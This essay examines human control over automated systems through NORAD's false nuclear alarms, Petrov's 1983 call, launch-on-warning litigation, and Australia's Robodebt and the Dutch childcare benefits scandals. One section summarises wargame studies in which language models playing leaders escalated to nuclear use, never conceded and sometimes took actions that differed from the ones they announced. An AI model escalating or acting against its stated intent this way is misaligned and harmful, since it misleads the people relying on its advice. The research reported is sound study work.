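On 9 November 1979, software that simulated a Soviet attack fed its data into NORAD's live warning displays. According to the National Security Archive, the screens showed 1,400 missiles. Earlier false warnings had looked like glitches, but this one had the pattern of an all-out strike on command centres, bombers and missile silos, as Wright (2015) explains in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*. NORAD sent up ten fighters, and the aircraft from which a president would direct a nuclear war took off without the president on board.

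In *NORAD False Alarm*, Odom (1979) relayed Brown's explanation, which was intended for Carter. Officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed within 60 seconds that something was wrong, because they also received data straight from the sensors. The satellites were working normally and showed no launches. The radars were also working and had detected none of the 200 or more submarine missiles on the NORAD display. The officers judged the attack false in under six minutes.

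Other accounts are less reassuring. The National Security Archive cites a record in which NORAD concluded, eight minutes after the warning, that an "attack was underway". The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons* (2015) states that missile crews went on the highest alert and bomber crews boarded their aircraft, whereas Brown told Carter that no nuclear forces had raised their alert level. Brown wrote within two weeks of the event, but he was defending a system he was responsible for.

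Nobody fully explained the failure. After four months of tests, Hartinger (1980), NORAD's commander, wrote that investigators could not reproduce it and left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it. Press reports blamed a staff member who had loaded the wrong tape. This is good evidence for the claim about knowledge, since the people who ran the system could not say why it had shown a nuclear attack. They did know that testing on the live computer was risky, and NORAD had asked for a separate test computer but not received the money.

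A simpler fault caused a false alarm the next year. At 2.26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, SAC's display showed two submarine missiles heading for the United States, and 18 seconds later it showed more. SAC telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of any launch. Bomber crews still started their engines, because aircraft that stay on the ground too long cannot escape an attack. SAC's display cleared and then showed land-based missiles, while the Pentagon's screens showed a different attack.

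Hart and Goldwater found that all the command posts rejected the data within minutes because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers didn't follow the pattern of a real attack, and the command posts were seeing different attacks. To check its lines, NORAD constantly sent out messages in the format of a real attack report, with zeros in place of the number of missiles. A 46-cent chip was randomly replacing zeros with 2s, and NORAD could not see what it was transmitting. Three days later, engineers reran the same set-up to find the fault and set off a second alarm, and bomber crews started their engines again.

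The alarm that came closest to reaching the president may have happened the same night. In Gates's account, Odom called Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski was convinced that the United States had to strike back and was a minute from calling Carter when Odom called again to say that other sensors showed nothing. The Archive dates this to November 1979, but Kimball (2019), of the Arms Control Association, dates it to 3 June 1980. The hour and a number like 2,200 fit June better. If the June date is right, Brzezinski was at home preparing to recommend retaliation based on data that the command posts were already rejecting.

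### What the Senate inquiry learned

Senators Hart and Goldwater reported that officers held 3,703 routine missile display conferences between January 1979 and June 1980, almost seven a day, and another 147 about possible threats. Only four alarms escalated to a threat assessment conference, and none to a missile attack conference. The senators concluded that the United States had not been close to launching a nuclear war, because the human part of the system had corrected the mechanical part.

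The June alarm left "an air of confusion", and the senators were less sure that the same officers could have recognised a real attack that began with stray data. To prevent a repeat, NORAD removed missile numbers from its test message and installed a display of its own outgoing messages. SAC told its duty officer to compare NORAD's data with the sensors', under most conditions, before alerting the crews. The senators also wanted the people who decide whether an attack is under way to remain separate from those who respond to it.

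Hart and Goldwater also recommended exempting the warning computers from purchasing rules that Congress applied to payroll machines as well. Partly because of those rules, the computers had taken from 1968 to 1979 to go from conception to service. Democratic procedure had slowed the replacement of equipment that could produce a false attack warning, which suggests that more oversight does not always mean more control.

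### Petrov, and the part played by luck

The best-known false alarm occurred in the Soviet Union on 26 September 1983, three weeks after a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty in a bunker near Moscow when the satellite warning system reported one American missile launch and then four more. Petrov told his superiors that the alarm was false. He reasoned that the United States would not start a nuclear war with five missiles, he distrusted the new system, and ground radar had not confirmed the launches. He later said he had been only about 50 percent sure. The satellites had mistaken sunlight on high clouds for rocket exhaust. Petrov could not have launched anything himself. If he had reported the attack as real, his superiors might still have concluded that the alarm was false, but they would have had less time to do so.

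Rules were the main safeguard in the American false alarms. They required evidence from two kinds of sensor, sent some data directly to each command post and called for several conferences before a warning on a display reached the president. Even a careful officer who saw only NORAD's processed data might have had no reason to doubt it. Petrov had much weaker support from the rules, and his own judgment counted for more. The Soviet Union later built Perimeter, which reduced the human role further. If contact with the leadership failed and nuclear explosions were detected, a few officers in a bunker could send launch orders to the whole missile force.

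It is harder to establish how much was luck. Huessy's *Reviewing a 1980 SASC Report* uses the Senate findings to argue that people exaggerate how near the alarms came to war. The political scientist Scott Sagan replies, in effect, that the circumstances were favourable. If a Soviet missile test or a severe crisis had coincided with the alarm, officers might have launched bombers or worse. The record is too short to decide between them. If each alarm serious enough for a threat assessment conference carried a one-in-a-hundred chance of catastrophe, four alarms would still pass safely 96 per cent of the time, so we can learn little from the good result of 1979–80. Over thirty years at the same rate there would be about 80 such alarms, and a catastrophe would be more likely than not.

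### *Johnson v. Weinberger*

Clifford Johnson, a computer manager at Stanford University, sued Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger with the support of Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility. Johnson argued that a policy of firing as soon as computers detected an attack violated Congress's authority to declare war. At the Ninth Circuit appeal hearing in *Johnson v. Weinberger* (1985), his lawyer asked the judges to declare the launch-on-warning capability itself unconstitutional.

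A federal district judge dismissed Johnson's case in July 1984 because it raised "political issues" that courts are not competent to decide. American courts leave such questions to the elected branches when the law gives judges no workable standard. The trial judge in *Greenham Women Against Cruise Missiles v. Reagan* (1985) used similar reasoning to refuse to rule on the deployment of cruise missiles, and the Second Circuit did not fault it. The Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal of Johnson's case on a different ground. The Los Angeles Times' *The State* (1985) reported that the judges found no evidence that the government had officially adopted launch on warning.

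That evidence was secret by design. President Ronald Reagan had signed a directive under which the United States would not irrevocably "rely on" launch on warning, but would leave Soviet planners with "strong uncertainty" about its response. The ambiguity was intended for Moscow, but it also left Johnson unable to prove his case. The judges did have a point, since including an option in a war plan is different from deciding to use it. Johnson's claim that computers would decide was also weak, because only people could order a launch. He could have made a stronger case that the timetable left the president with almost no information except what the computers provided.

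Both grounds for dismissal left the matter to Congress, whose record was mixed. GAO (1981), a report by Congress's audit office, had found that the warning system fell short of what it needed because of poor management and inadequate computers. Congress recommended quarterly progress reports. Four years later, GAO's *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System* found that false events were still occurring and that there was no evidence anyone was submitting the progress reports.

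### Human control as policy

Successive US presidents have kept the ability to launch promptly, although George W. Bush and Barack Obama both criticised it. Governments have begun to promise that AI will not make the decision to use nuclear weapons. On 16 November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people must keep control over that decision. The following month Congress included a similar policy in the annual defence act, stating that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that carrying out a president's decision requires positive human action.

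The US–China statement has no means of verification, and both texts mainly protect human control over the final decision to launch. A president could comply with both and still order a launch because software wrongly reported an attack. In its 2022 nuclear review, the Biden administration went further and promised to keep a human in the loop for actions critical to "informing and executing" the president's decision, but a later administration can change that policy without a vote.

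Little is publicly known about the AI now used in nuclear warning. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, said in 2024 that AI should support the command's decisions but never make them. Software could take less than a second to make the comparison that officers made in 1979, leaving the president more time. But if one model merged satellite and radar data into a single assessment, the officers would lose the separate sources that exposed the errors of 1979 and 1980.

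### Language models as national leaders

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) also tested how language models act as national leaders. They put one model at a time in control of eight simulated nations for 14 turns. The nations chose from 27 actions, from trade talks to nuclear attack, and a separate model described the consequences. All five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, escalated in ways that were hard to predict. They tended towards arms races and in rare cases used nuclear weapons. Those models are now several generations old, and the researchers warned that the wording of the prompts probably affected the results.

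Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, studied two-sided crises more closely. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's move, announced an intended action and privately chose an action, which could differ from the announced one. The actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

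At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. Eight of the available actions were concessions, and no model ever chose one. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it deliberately in one game. In the other two, GPT-5.2 chose a lesser nuclear step, and a rule simulating accidents raised it to the maximum.

GPT-5.2's behaviour changed most under deadlines. In open-ended games it used tactical nuclear weapons 17 per cent of the time and lost every game it did not play against itself. In games with a deadline it used them every time and won three-quarters of the games. Payne could not fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario because the two changed together.

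The game's scoring also encouraged escalation. The side that took the more aggressive action generally gained territory, and a large enough lead ended the game, so a model that never conceded may just have been responding to the rules. Payne did not test human players for comparison, though he cites a 2024 experiment in which models were more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated US–China crisis. Twenty-one games are also too few to estimate rates precisely, and developers have since released newer models.

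Payne notes that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions. They are more likely to serve as advisers, and Rivera and colleagues warned that officials might come to follow a model's advice with little thought, an especially dangerous form of automation bias. A defence ministry that tests such an adviser without a time limit could find it as restrained as GPT-5.2 was in the open-ended games. It should repeat the test with a deadline of a few minutes, because a president would have no longer than that.

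## Robodebt, Australia's automated welfare debts

Robodebt is the popular name for a scheme in which the Australian government used software to claim debts from current and former welfare recipients between 2015 and 2019. The government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, according to Federal Court judge Beach (2026) in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*. The officials and ministers responsible had more than four years to check the scheme, whereas a president has minutes to check a missile warning. Some of those officials and ministers knew of legal advice against Robodebt before it began.

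Most of what the public knows about how the scheme worked internally comes from the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), which had the power to compel evidence. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), a blog post, reproduces the overview from the commission's final report.

### How the software produced a debt

Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight. Recipients reported those earnings to Centrelink, the welfare agency, while employers gave the tax office a single figure for the year or for the period worked. The Department of Human Services, which ran Centrelink, compared the two and asked people to explain any difference online. If someone did not reply, could not disprove the employer's figure or agreed with it, the software used income averaging, which spread that figure evenly over the period the employer had given. That period was often the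 whole tax year. Wherever the average exceeded what a person could earn without losing benefit, the software recorded an overpayment. The department demanded the money back, often with a 10 per cent penalty.

Suppose a student earns A$1,200 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then spends 13 fortnights on benefit with no earnings. Her employer reports A$15,600 for the year, which averages A$600 a fortnight. Suppose also, for simplicity, that the full benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$300.

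| Per fortnight | 13 fortnights at work | 13 fortnights on benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | A$1,200 | A$0 |
| Averaged earnings | A$600 | A$600 |
| Benefit she received | A$0 | A$500 |
| Benefit due on averaged earnings | Not claimed | A$350 |

The software calculates an overpayment of A$150 for each fortnight she was on benefit, a total of A$1,950, or A$2,145 with the penalty. She owes none of it. If she had earned A$600 every fortnight of the year, she could have claimed A$350 in each fortnight she worked, but the scheme counted only overpayments. The department already had her correct report of zero earnings.

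Averaging is accurate for someone who earns the same wage all year. It works badly for casual workers, and especially for students, because the tax year and the academic year do not coincide. The welfare researcher Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the Royal Commission, made this point in an article for Austaxpolicy.

### From 20,000 reviews a year to 20,000 letters a week

Centrelink had compared its records with the tax office's for years, but a discrepancy used to be only the start of an inquiry. Each year, compliance officers read the roughly 20,000 most suspicious files, contacted the recipients and, if necessary, required employers to supply payment details. They used averaging in limited circumstances, often when the recipient agreed that it matched what they had earned.

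Robodebt at first covered 866,857 discrepancies from three tax years, and the government later added five more years. From September 2016 the department sent 20,000 letters a week. If a proper review takes an officer one hour, about 12 full-time officers can review 20,000 files a year, but reviewing 20,000 a week would take about 600. The department did not hire them, because the savings it had promised depended on removing people from the process. It left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters so that recipients would have to respond online.

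The scheme shifted the work of checking to recipients, who had to prove what they had earned up to five years earlier, although the department had told them on its website to keep payslips for six months. Some former employers had closed, and some letters went to old addresses. In pilots in 2015, only about 40 per cent of people contacted the department, so it could have predicted that it would average the income of most people who did not respond. By 27 January 2017 it had raised debts based on averaged income against 99,404 people, 76 per cent of those who had gone through the online system. The debt notices did not explain the calculation.

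### What Cabinet approved

Lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, advised in late 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the law, which required the use of actual fortnightly income. In February 2015, Human Services told ministers in a briefing that the plan would need new legislation. Scott Morrison, then social services minister and later prime minister, signed the briefing on 20 February and told officials to develop the plan.

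The version that went to Cabinet's spending committee omitted income averaging. It said that no legislation was needed and that the way officials assessed income would not change. The committee approved it on 25 March, as one of 51 social services proposals in that year's budget.

Parliament therefore never debated a bill to permit averaging. Such a bill would have had to retrospectively change the basis on which people had received benefits for years, and the Royal Commission was certain that it would have met opposition. Officials bypassed democratic deliberation with a few misleading sentences, months before the online system existed, so machine speed played no part.

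The Royal Commission concluded that Morrison "allowed Cabinet to be misled" because he failed to ask why the need for legislation had disappeared. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) examined only whether six people had acted corruptly. It found that Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, had intentionally misled Social Services officials helping to prepare the Cabinet submission, and that Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. It cleared the other four, including Morrison, of corrupt conduct. It did not refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors, because there was too little admissible evidence to prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt.

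### How each check performed

By January 2017 newspapers and social media were full of stories about plainly wrong debts. The Australian Council of Social Service, which represents community services, had already written to the minister to explain why averaging produced these errors. The department paused the scheme to fix practical problems and then resumed it. The human services minister, Alan Tudge, released information about recipients to the media. The Royal Commission called this an abuse of his power because it discouraged criticism.

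The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, opened an inquiry that same month. Social Services first supplied only a new opinion from one of its own lawyers, which allowed averaging "as a last resort" and cited no statute or case. When the Ombudsman pressed for earlier advice, officials handed over the 2014 opinion and said Human Services had since changed the process to let people correct the figures, but the plan had always included that opportunity. In April the Ombudsman concluded that the scheme was lawful. Officials had deceived the office, but it could have asked for independent advice, since it had two conflicting legal opinions and an explanation that, in the Royal Commission's view, made no sense.

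People could also take a debt to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviewed government decisions. Kyrou (2024) reports in *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration* that between 2016 and 2022, tribunal members questioned the legal basis of averaging in 431 first-level decisions and accepted it in about 114. In March 2017 one member, the law professor Terry Carney, held that averaging could not prove a debt. The department's lawyers found no grounds to challenge his decision, but the department kept averaging and did not mention his decision to the tribunal in later cases.

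The tribunal did not publish first-level decisions, and the department never appealed to the second level, where decisions usually become public. In May 2018 one official document advised against an appeal because it would put averaging "squarely into the public arena". So the tribunal's hundreds of rulings against the department protected the people who had complained, while the policy continued for everyone else.

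The Senate's Community Affairs References Committee held hearings around the country and in June 2017 recommended that the government put the scheme on hold until it was fair. Government senators dissented, and the government carried on because the recommendation was not binding. In a second inquiry, begun in 2019, ministers refused to give senators the legal advice on the scheme. The committee put the harm on the public record, but it lacked the documents that would have settled whether Robodebt was legal.

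In February 2019 Victoria Legal Aid, a publicly funded law service, sued in the Federal Court on behalf of a nurse, Madeleine Masterton. The department recalculated her debt as zero, which left her with nothing to dispute. Another client, Deanna Amato, sued in June. The government now had to defend averaging before a judge, and it asked the Solicitor-General, its most senior barrister, whether it could. The Solicitor-General advised in September that it could not. On 19 November the government stopped raising debts on averaging alone, and eight days later the court declared, with the government's consent, that Amato's debt was unlawful.

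Litigation stopped Robodebt about four and a half years after the first pilot and nearly five years after the first legal warning. The court cases took nine months. Most of the delay came before them, because officials withheld what they knew from bodies that could have acted on it, and because recipients with small debts had little reason to fund a lawsuit.

### Refunds and settlements

In 2020 the government promised to cancel the averaged debts and refund what it had collected. A class action settlement in 2021 added about A$112 million. The larger sum in the headline of The New Daily's *‘Shameful chapter’: Court approves $1.2b Robodebt settlement* (2021) also includes the refunds and cancelled debts. Bernard Murphy, the judge who approved the settlement, was not convinced that the government had known from the start that the scheme was unlawful. He thought a "stuff-up" was more likely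 than a conspiracy.

The Royal Commission then released thousands of documents, many of which the recipients' lawyers had never seen. Two recipients used them to seek an appeal against the settlement, arguing that officials knew the scheme was unlawful or were recklessly indifferent to whether it was. On 23 June 2026 Justice Beach approved a new settlement of up to A$548.5 million, including A$475 million in compensation. No court has tried the allegation about what officials knew, though Beach thought the case was stronger for the period from 2017, when the problems had become obvious.

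About 116,000 people had registered by the time of the judgment. Most of those eligible can take a fixed payment of A$1,000 or A$1,750, or claim for their individual losses. Close relatives can also claim if they suffered psychiatric illness after a death to which a Robodebt materially contributed. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* gives October 2026 to March 2027 as the dates for the fixed payments and mid-2028, 13 years after the pilot, for the first individual payments.

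### A failure of simple arithmetic

Robodebt relied on a simple calculation, division by 26, unlike the programs Weizenbaum feared institutions would come to depend on, which would be too large for anyone to understand. The Royal Commission, as quoted in iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*, described the automation as a rigid "system of business rules". It had none of the opacity of the self-learning risk model in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. In-house lawyers identified the legal flaw before the online system was built, and a welfare charity explained the arithmetic to the minister within three months of the full launch.

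As critics of AI predict, only a few people had the crucial knowledge, but that knowledge was about law. A small group of officials knew what the lawyers had advised and what the tribunal kept deciding, while Cabinet, the Ombudsman and the recipients did not. Critics of the scheme had already worked out most of what they could have learned from the source code, but publishing the 2014 legal advice might have ended the scheme in its first year.

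Automation turned a bad rule into hundreds of thousands of bad debts and removed the staff best placed to object. A defender of the criticism can therefore argue that the number of cases mattered even if the size of the program did not. On this view, the department could hardly have sent 20,000 letters a week without automation, and officers who read each file would have noticed students with no income. The argument is only partly right, because in 2015 the department also ran a manual version in which people did the work and still raised debts from the employer's figure when nobody replied, which was just as unlawful. The high volume may even have helped to expose the rule, since a few thousand wrong debts a year would have attracted fewer journalists.

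Robodebt is therefore weak evidence that growing AI systems erode control. It is much better evidence that an institution can stop checking when the checks cost money, and that software makes this easy. A more capable system could have compared each average with the fortnightly reports on file and referred the student's case to an officer, but the department could already have programmed that comparison in 2015.

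### Reform since 2023

The Royal Commission made 57 recommendations by its own count. The Australian Government counted 56 and accepted all of them, at least in principle. It has since tightened the rules on legal advice in budget proposals and on how agencies respond to the Ombudsman. The National Anti-Corruption Commission thought these changes should be enough to prevent the same kind of corruption.

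Parliament also replaced the tribunal in 2024. The new Administrative Review Tribunal must report systemic problems to ministers and publish decisions that reach significant conclusions of law. It can also compel an agency to attend a hearing. A senior panel can issue guidance that most members must consider in similar cases. The law also revived the Administrative Review Council, a watchdog that had lost its funding in the 2015–16 budget that introduced Robodebt. Kyrou, then president of the old tribunal, believed that the tribunal would have confronted the scheme by March 2017 if these rules had been in place. He acknowledged that the department could still have avoided a ruling by settling, much as it did with Masterton.

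Australia does not yet have the general law on automated decisions that the Royal Commission proposed. The law would give people a clear way to seek review, require agencies to explain their systems in plain language, and open the rules and algorithms to independent experts. A public consultation on reform closed in January 2025 (Attorney-General's Department, *Automated Decision-Making Reform*). Eighteen months later, the government announced that the Attorney-General would lead work on a framework (Pollock, 2026, *Govt to develop framework regulating the use of ADM within federal agencies*).

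Kate Chaney, an independent MP, introduced her own bill on 7 September 2026. According to OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026), it would require risk assessments, explanations for the people affected, a public register of systems and a way for humans to override systems in high-risk uses. The Ombudsman would audit the systems. The bill had reached only its second reading stage when it was introduced, and private members' bills seldom pass without government support.

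Two smaller measures are further along. From 10 December 2026, organisations covered by the Privacy Act must describe their use of automated decisions in their privacy policies, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Automated Decision Making* (2025) explains. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note—Automated decision making* (2026) tells officials that a system needs express authority in legislation before it can make decisions under that legislation. This is the right rule for Robodebt, but the note is for officials preparing a bill, and those behind Robodebt told Cabinet they did not need one.

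Carney argues in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* that the reforms protect individual rights better but do little about the structural causes of such schemes. Meanwhile, the government is extending automation. Kate Chaney's *Safeguards Are Urgently Needed to Prevent a Robodebt Repeat* (2026) criticises new tools in aged care and disability support that leave staff little room to override the result. In October 2026 the employment department confirmed that it would resume some of the most severe automated welfare penalties, more than two years after it began suspending them over IT errors and failures to apply the law correctly. The department promised IT changes and better training, but advocates told Brookes in *‘Flawed and dangerous’ welfare compliance reboot* (2026) that the government had not shown how it had fixed the unlawful decisions.

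## The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Between 2005 and 2019 the Dutch tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters and made many repay a full year's childcare benefit or more. Its benefits office, Toeslagen, pays the benefit in advance to about 583,000 households. From 2013 Toeslagen used a self-learning model to choose which claims its staff would check, whereas Robodebt applied one fixed formula to everybody. The model became the most notorious part of the scandal, although most of the financial harm came from rules and decisions that did not depend on it.

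### How the model chose claims

On 21 April 2013 a television programme reported that a gang had registered Bulgarians at Dutch addresses and collected benefits in their names. Four days later, senior tax officials decided to speed up work on a risk model that the consultancy Deloitte had proposed that month. Staff developed, tested and began using it over the long weekend of King Willem-Alexander's inauguration. They wrote no functional design and did no privacy assessment, according to *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024), the report of a full parliamentary inquiry by the Dutch House of Representatives.

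The model learned from thousands of claims that staff had already marked as correct or incorrect. It gave more weight to features that were much more common among the incorrect ones. The Dutch Ministry of Finance (2021) told parliament that these features included income, benefit debts, the number of children, whether the parent had a partner, the distance between home and childcare, and whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Not having Dutch nationality raised the score, but Dutch citizens with a second nationality counted as Dutch.

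Each month, before payments went out, the model scored every pending claim between 0 and 1, with an average of 0.05. The data protection regulator, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, states in *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag* that the 100 highest-scoring claims went to staff for a manual check. Toeslagen held back the payment, or the increase the parent had asked for, until a reviewer had decided, so on paper the model only supported a decision made by a person.

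Staff later retrained the model on the results of these checks, along with some claims picked at random. Retraining can correct a model only if the claims are labelled correctly. Suppose staff check 100 Dutch and 100 foreign applicants, and ten in each group have made a real mistake. Ten more foreign applicants do not understand the letter asking for documents, so the office marks their claims as incorrect too. A model trained on these results would rate foreign applicants as twice as likely to be wrong, and further checks of the same kind would seem to confirm that rating. The ministry admitted that Toeslagen had wrongly cut benefits when parents sent no documents or its own staff failed to record them.

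Officials had included nationality in the childcare model partly because of the Bulgarian fraud. The weight of the nationality question fell as the model received more examples of correct claims from foreigners, which gave officials a reason to remove it, and Toeslagen dropped it in October 2018. But the inquiry also lists the age of an applicant's citizen service number as an input. Immigrants receive that number when they arrive, so its age can indicate a migration background.

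The ministry wrote in its letter that in 2013 Toeslagen staff checked these inputs for statistical links with incorrect claims and used only those with predictive value. The inquiry found that nobody had tested the inputs' validity or reliability. Both accounts could be partly true, because staff may have found that an input correlated with errors in old claims without testing whether it predicted errors in new ones.

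### What the reviewer could not see

A lack of information weakened the review, not the number of claims, since Toeslagen matched the number it selected to the staff available. Reviewers could read the claim, compare it with the legal requirements and ask the parent for documents, but they could not see the risk score or the features behind it.

Hiding the score kept reviewers from deferring to it, but they still knew that the system had picked the claim. They could not tell a parent why, or easily notice that one feature kept causing the system to select harmless cases. In 2021 Toeslagen tried the opposite approach in a pilot with 500 rent-benefit claims, in which reviewers knew the reason for each selection and told the applicant.

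Amnesty International called the model a black box that led to "a black hole of accountability". That fairly describes what parents and reviewers faced, but specialists inside Toeslagen could see more of how the model worked. Each round of training produced a scorecard with the points for every input, and the regulator obtained eight of these scorecards.

In late 2019, officials described the 1,000 highest-scoring childcare claims to an advisory committee. Parents without Dutch nationality, single parents and families with incomes below €20,000 were over-represented. Low-income families receive the largest benefits, which explains part of the pattern, but the ministry could not rule out bias. Over the years, Toeslagen had evaluated the model's technical performance and financial yield but had not properly examined whom it selected. A table of the highest-scoring claims would have been enough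 to raise the alarm much earlier, and officials could have made one without understanding every weight in the model.

### The all-or-nothing rule

A high score led to a check and a delay. The ruinous debts came from Toeslagen's practice of reclaiming the whole year's benefit over a single error. The inquiry committee gives examples of such errors in the Dutch House of Representatives' *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2024), including a wrong date of birth, a missing signature and incomplete proof of payment.

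Suppose a mother's childcare costs €12,000 a year and the benefit covers €11,000. She must pay the other €1,000 but can prove she paid only €900. In 2014 tax officials proposed reclaiming just the unpaid contribution in such cases, which would have cost her €100. Under the all-or-nothing rule, she owed the full €11,000, or €458 a month for two years on the standard repayment plan.

Parents could ask for a repayment plan based on what they could afford, unless officials decided that the debt was due to malice or gross negligence. Officials applied that label to between 25,000 and 35,000 people from 2012 to 2019. In a later sample, 94 per cent of the labels were unjustified by the standards of 2020, according to the Dutch House of Representatives' *Unprecedented injustice* (2020). An internal memo from 2016 proposed clearing a backlog of 7,000 requests by automatically applying the label to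 anyone who owed more than €3,000 in childcare benefit. It is not known whether officials acted on it.

The law did not explicitly require the all-or-nothing rule. In 2009 the State Advocate, the government's lawyer, advised that Toeslagen could reclaim less and should judge each case on its merits, but also said a case could be made for the strict reading. Toeslagen chose the strict reading, and the Council of State, the highest court for these cases, upheld it until October 2019.

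Lawmakers ruled out exceptions because of the size of the benefits system, almost a decade before the risk model existed. In 2004 the Council of State, which also advises on bills, recommended a hardship clause for extreme cases. The cabinet refused, in effect because an office with so many payments to make had to work mechanically.

### Searches by nationality

Officials also profiled people without the model. An example scoring sheet from 2010 gave an applicant 10 points for a foreign nationality and 30 for being Nigerian or Dominican. In January 2014, after a tip about 120 to 150 suspicious tax returns linked to a Ghanaian organisation in Amsterdam, Toeslagen searched for every benefit claimant with Ghanaian nationality and found 6,047 who had applied for childcare benefit. The regulator could not work out why a tip about so few people had led to a search for all Ghanaian claimants, and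 Toeslagen's own analysis found no clear link between nationality and abuse. A month after the Ghanaian search, officials ran a similar one for Bulgarians.

An anti-fraud team called CAF investigated childcare agencies, and Toeslagen sometimes stopped the benefits of an agency's customers as a group before looking at any individual parent. Officials talked of an "80/20" approach, which assumed that 80 per cent of the parents were in the wrong and 20 per cent were innocent, but they had no data for either figure. The team sometimes added the model's risk scores to its files, but the tax authority said it did not use them to choose cases.

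The model is very unlikely to have picked out most of the scandal's victims. At 100 claims a month from April 2013 until Toeslagen stopped using it in November 2019, it would have sent about 7,900 childcare claims to reviewers. The government has since recognised roughly 40,000 parents as victims. This comparison is rough, because the monthly number may have varied and a check could affect a family for years.

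### Fines and compensation

The Dutch data protection regulator fined the finance minister €2.75 million for the unlawful use of nationality data (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, *Besluit tot boeteoplegging*, 2021). The next year it imposed another fine of €3.7 million for a blacklist of suspected fraudsters that covered more than benefits (Dutch News, *Tax office fined €3.7m for breaking privacy law with fraud suspect blacklist*, 2022). The fines put the violations on record but did little to deter new ones, since they moved public money from one part of the state to another.

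About 70,000 people applied for compensation before the deadline at the end of 2023. Each recognised victim receives at least €30,000 and can claim more for larger losses. For 40,000 parents, the minimum payments alone come to some €1.2 billion. In early 2024 many were still waiting. One couple told Dutch News (*Childcare benefit victims criticise slow pace of redress*, 2024) that they were still fighting to get their children back from foster care. In April 2024 the inquiry committee wrote that compensation was not going well and was causing more distrust. The government was still working through claims in 2025.

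### Questions, answers and a resignation

The National Ombudsman reported in August 2017 on several hundred families whose benefits Toeslagen had stopped in an investigation called CAF 11. When members of parliament asked whether these parents had suffered unnecessarily, Eric Wiebes, the junior finance minister, replied in September that there was no evidence of it. He later called his answer idiotic. In a memo that March, a senior legal specialist at Toeslagen had already advised compensating the parents, but nobody showed it to Wiebes.

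In July 2017 the tax authority also told the data protection regulator, incorrectly, that nationality played no part in selecting parents for extra checks. The director of Toeslagen corrected this only in April 2019.

Two members of parliament, Pieter Omtzigt of the governing Christian Democrats and Renske Leijten of the opposition Socialist Party, kept asking questions. In Dutch News' *Renske Leijten* (2020), Leijten argues that officials had systematically missed the warning signs. In December 2019 some parents received their own files with much of the text blacked out, and Wiebes's successor, Menno Snel, resigned that month. The cabinet also withheld documents from parliament, saying they contained officials' personal opinions. The most important parts of the 2017 memo reached members only after someone read them out at a public hearing.

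The hearing was part of a parliamentary interrogation in November 2020. The committee, on which Leijten sat, questioned ministers and senior officials under oath and reported on 17 December. It found that the administration, the legislature and the courts had all breached basic principles of the rule of law. The risk profiles were outside its remit, so the best-known report on the scandal hardly examined the model.

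Prime Minister Mark Rutte's government resigned on 15 January 2021. In its response to the report, the Dutch government expressed deep shame. A general election was only two months away. Rutte stayed on as caretaker and went on to lead the next government.

Parliament still knew little about the model. In October 2021, Leijten asked the government to publish it. The finance ministry replied that it could not turn a computer application into readable documents at the press of a button, and sent an explanation with more than 70 attachments. According to a letter from the benefits directorate (DG Toeslagen, 2025), Omtzigt and another MP were still asking in January 2025 for a last attempt to reconstruct how the model came about. Part of the record is gone. The regulator found no documentation of training before March 2016, and an employee had deleted the results of many searches by nationality.

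### What parliament found about itself

Parliament set up the full inquiry in February 2022. Its committee held 40 public hearings and reported two years later that the House of Representatives had failed as both lawmaker and overseer. The House's official English summary covers the main points, but the Dutch report explains more fully how it happened.

Members of the House often spotted the flaws in a bill, asked good questions about them and then voted for it. They never put an amendment for a general hardship clause to a vote. When the cabinet wanted to hurry a tougher law on welfare fraud through parliament, partly for budget reasons, they agreed before seeing the final text of the decree that set out the details. The House controls its own agenda, so ministers needed its consent to move that fast.

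Members of parliament and journalists also pushed each other to demand increasingly harsh action against fraud. The committee acknowledged that ministers had often given critical members false reassurance, and that the scandal would not have come to light without a few persistent members and reporters. This makes it hard to blame the technology for bypassing deliberation. Parliament had years to debate the benefits laws and passed them, but officials adopted the model in days, without a vote.

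### The SyRI judgment

One of the bills that passed without a plenary debate allowed agencies to link their files to detect fraud. The Council of State had warned that it threatened privacy. The bill gave a legal basis to SyRI (System Risk Indication), which combined data on matters such as work, taxes, benefits, debts and housing to flag people for investigation. Local authorities used it in poorer neighbourhoods.

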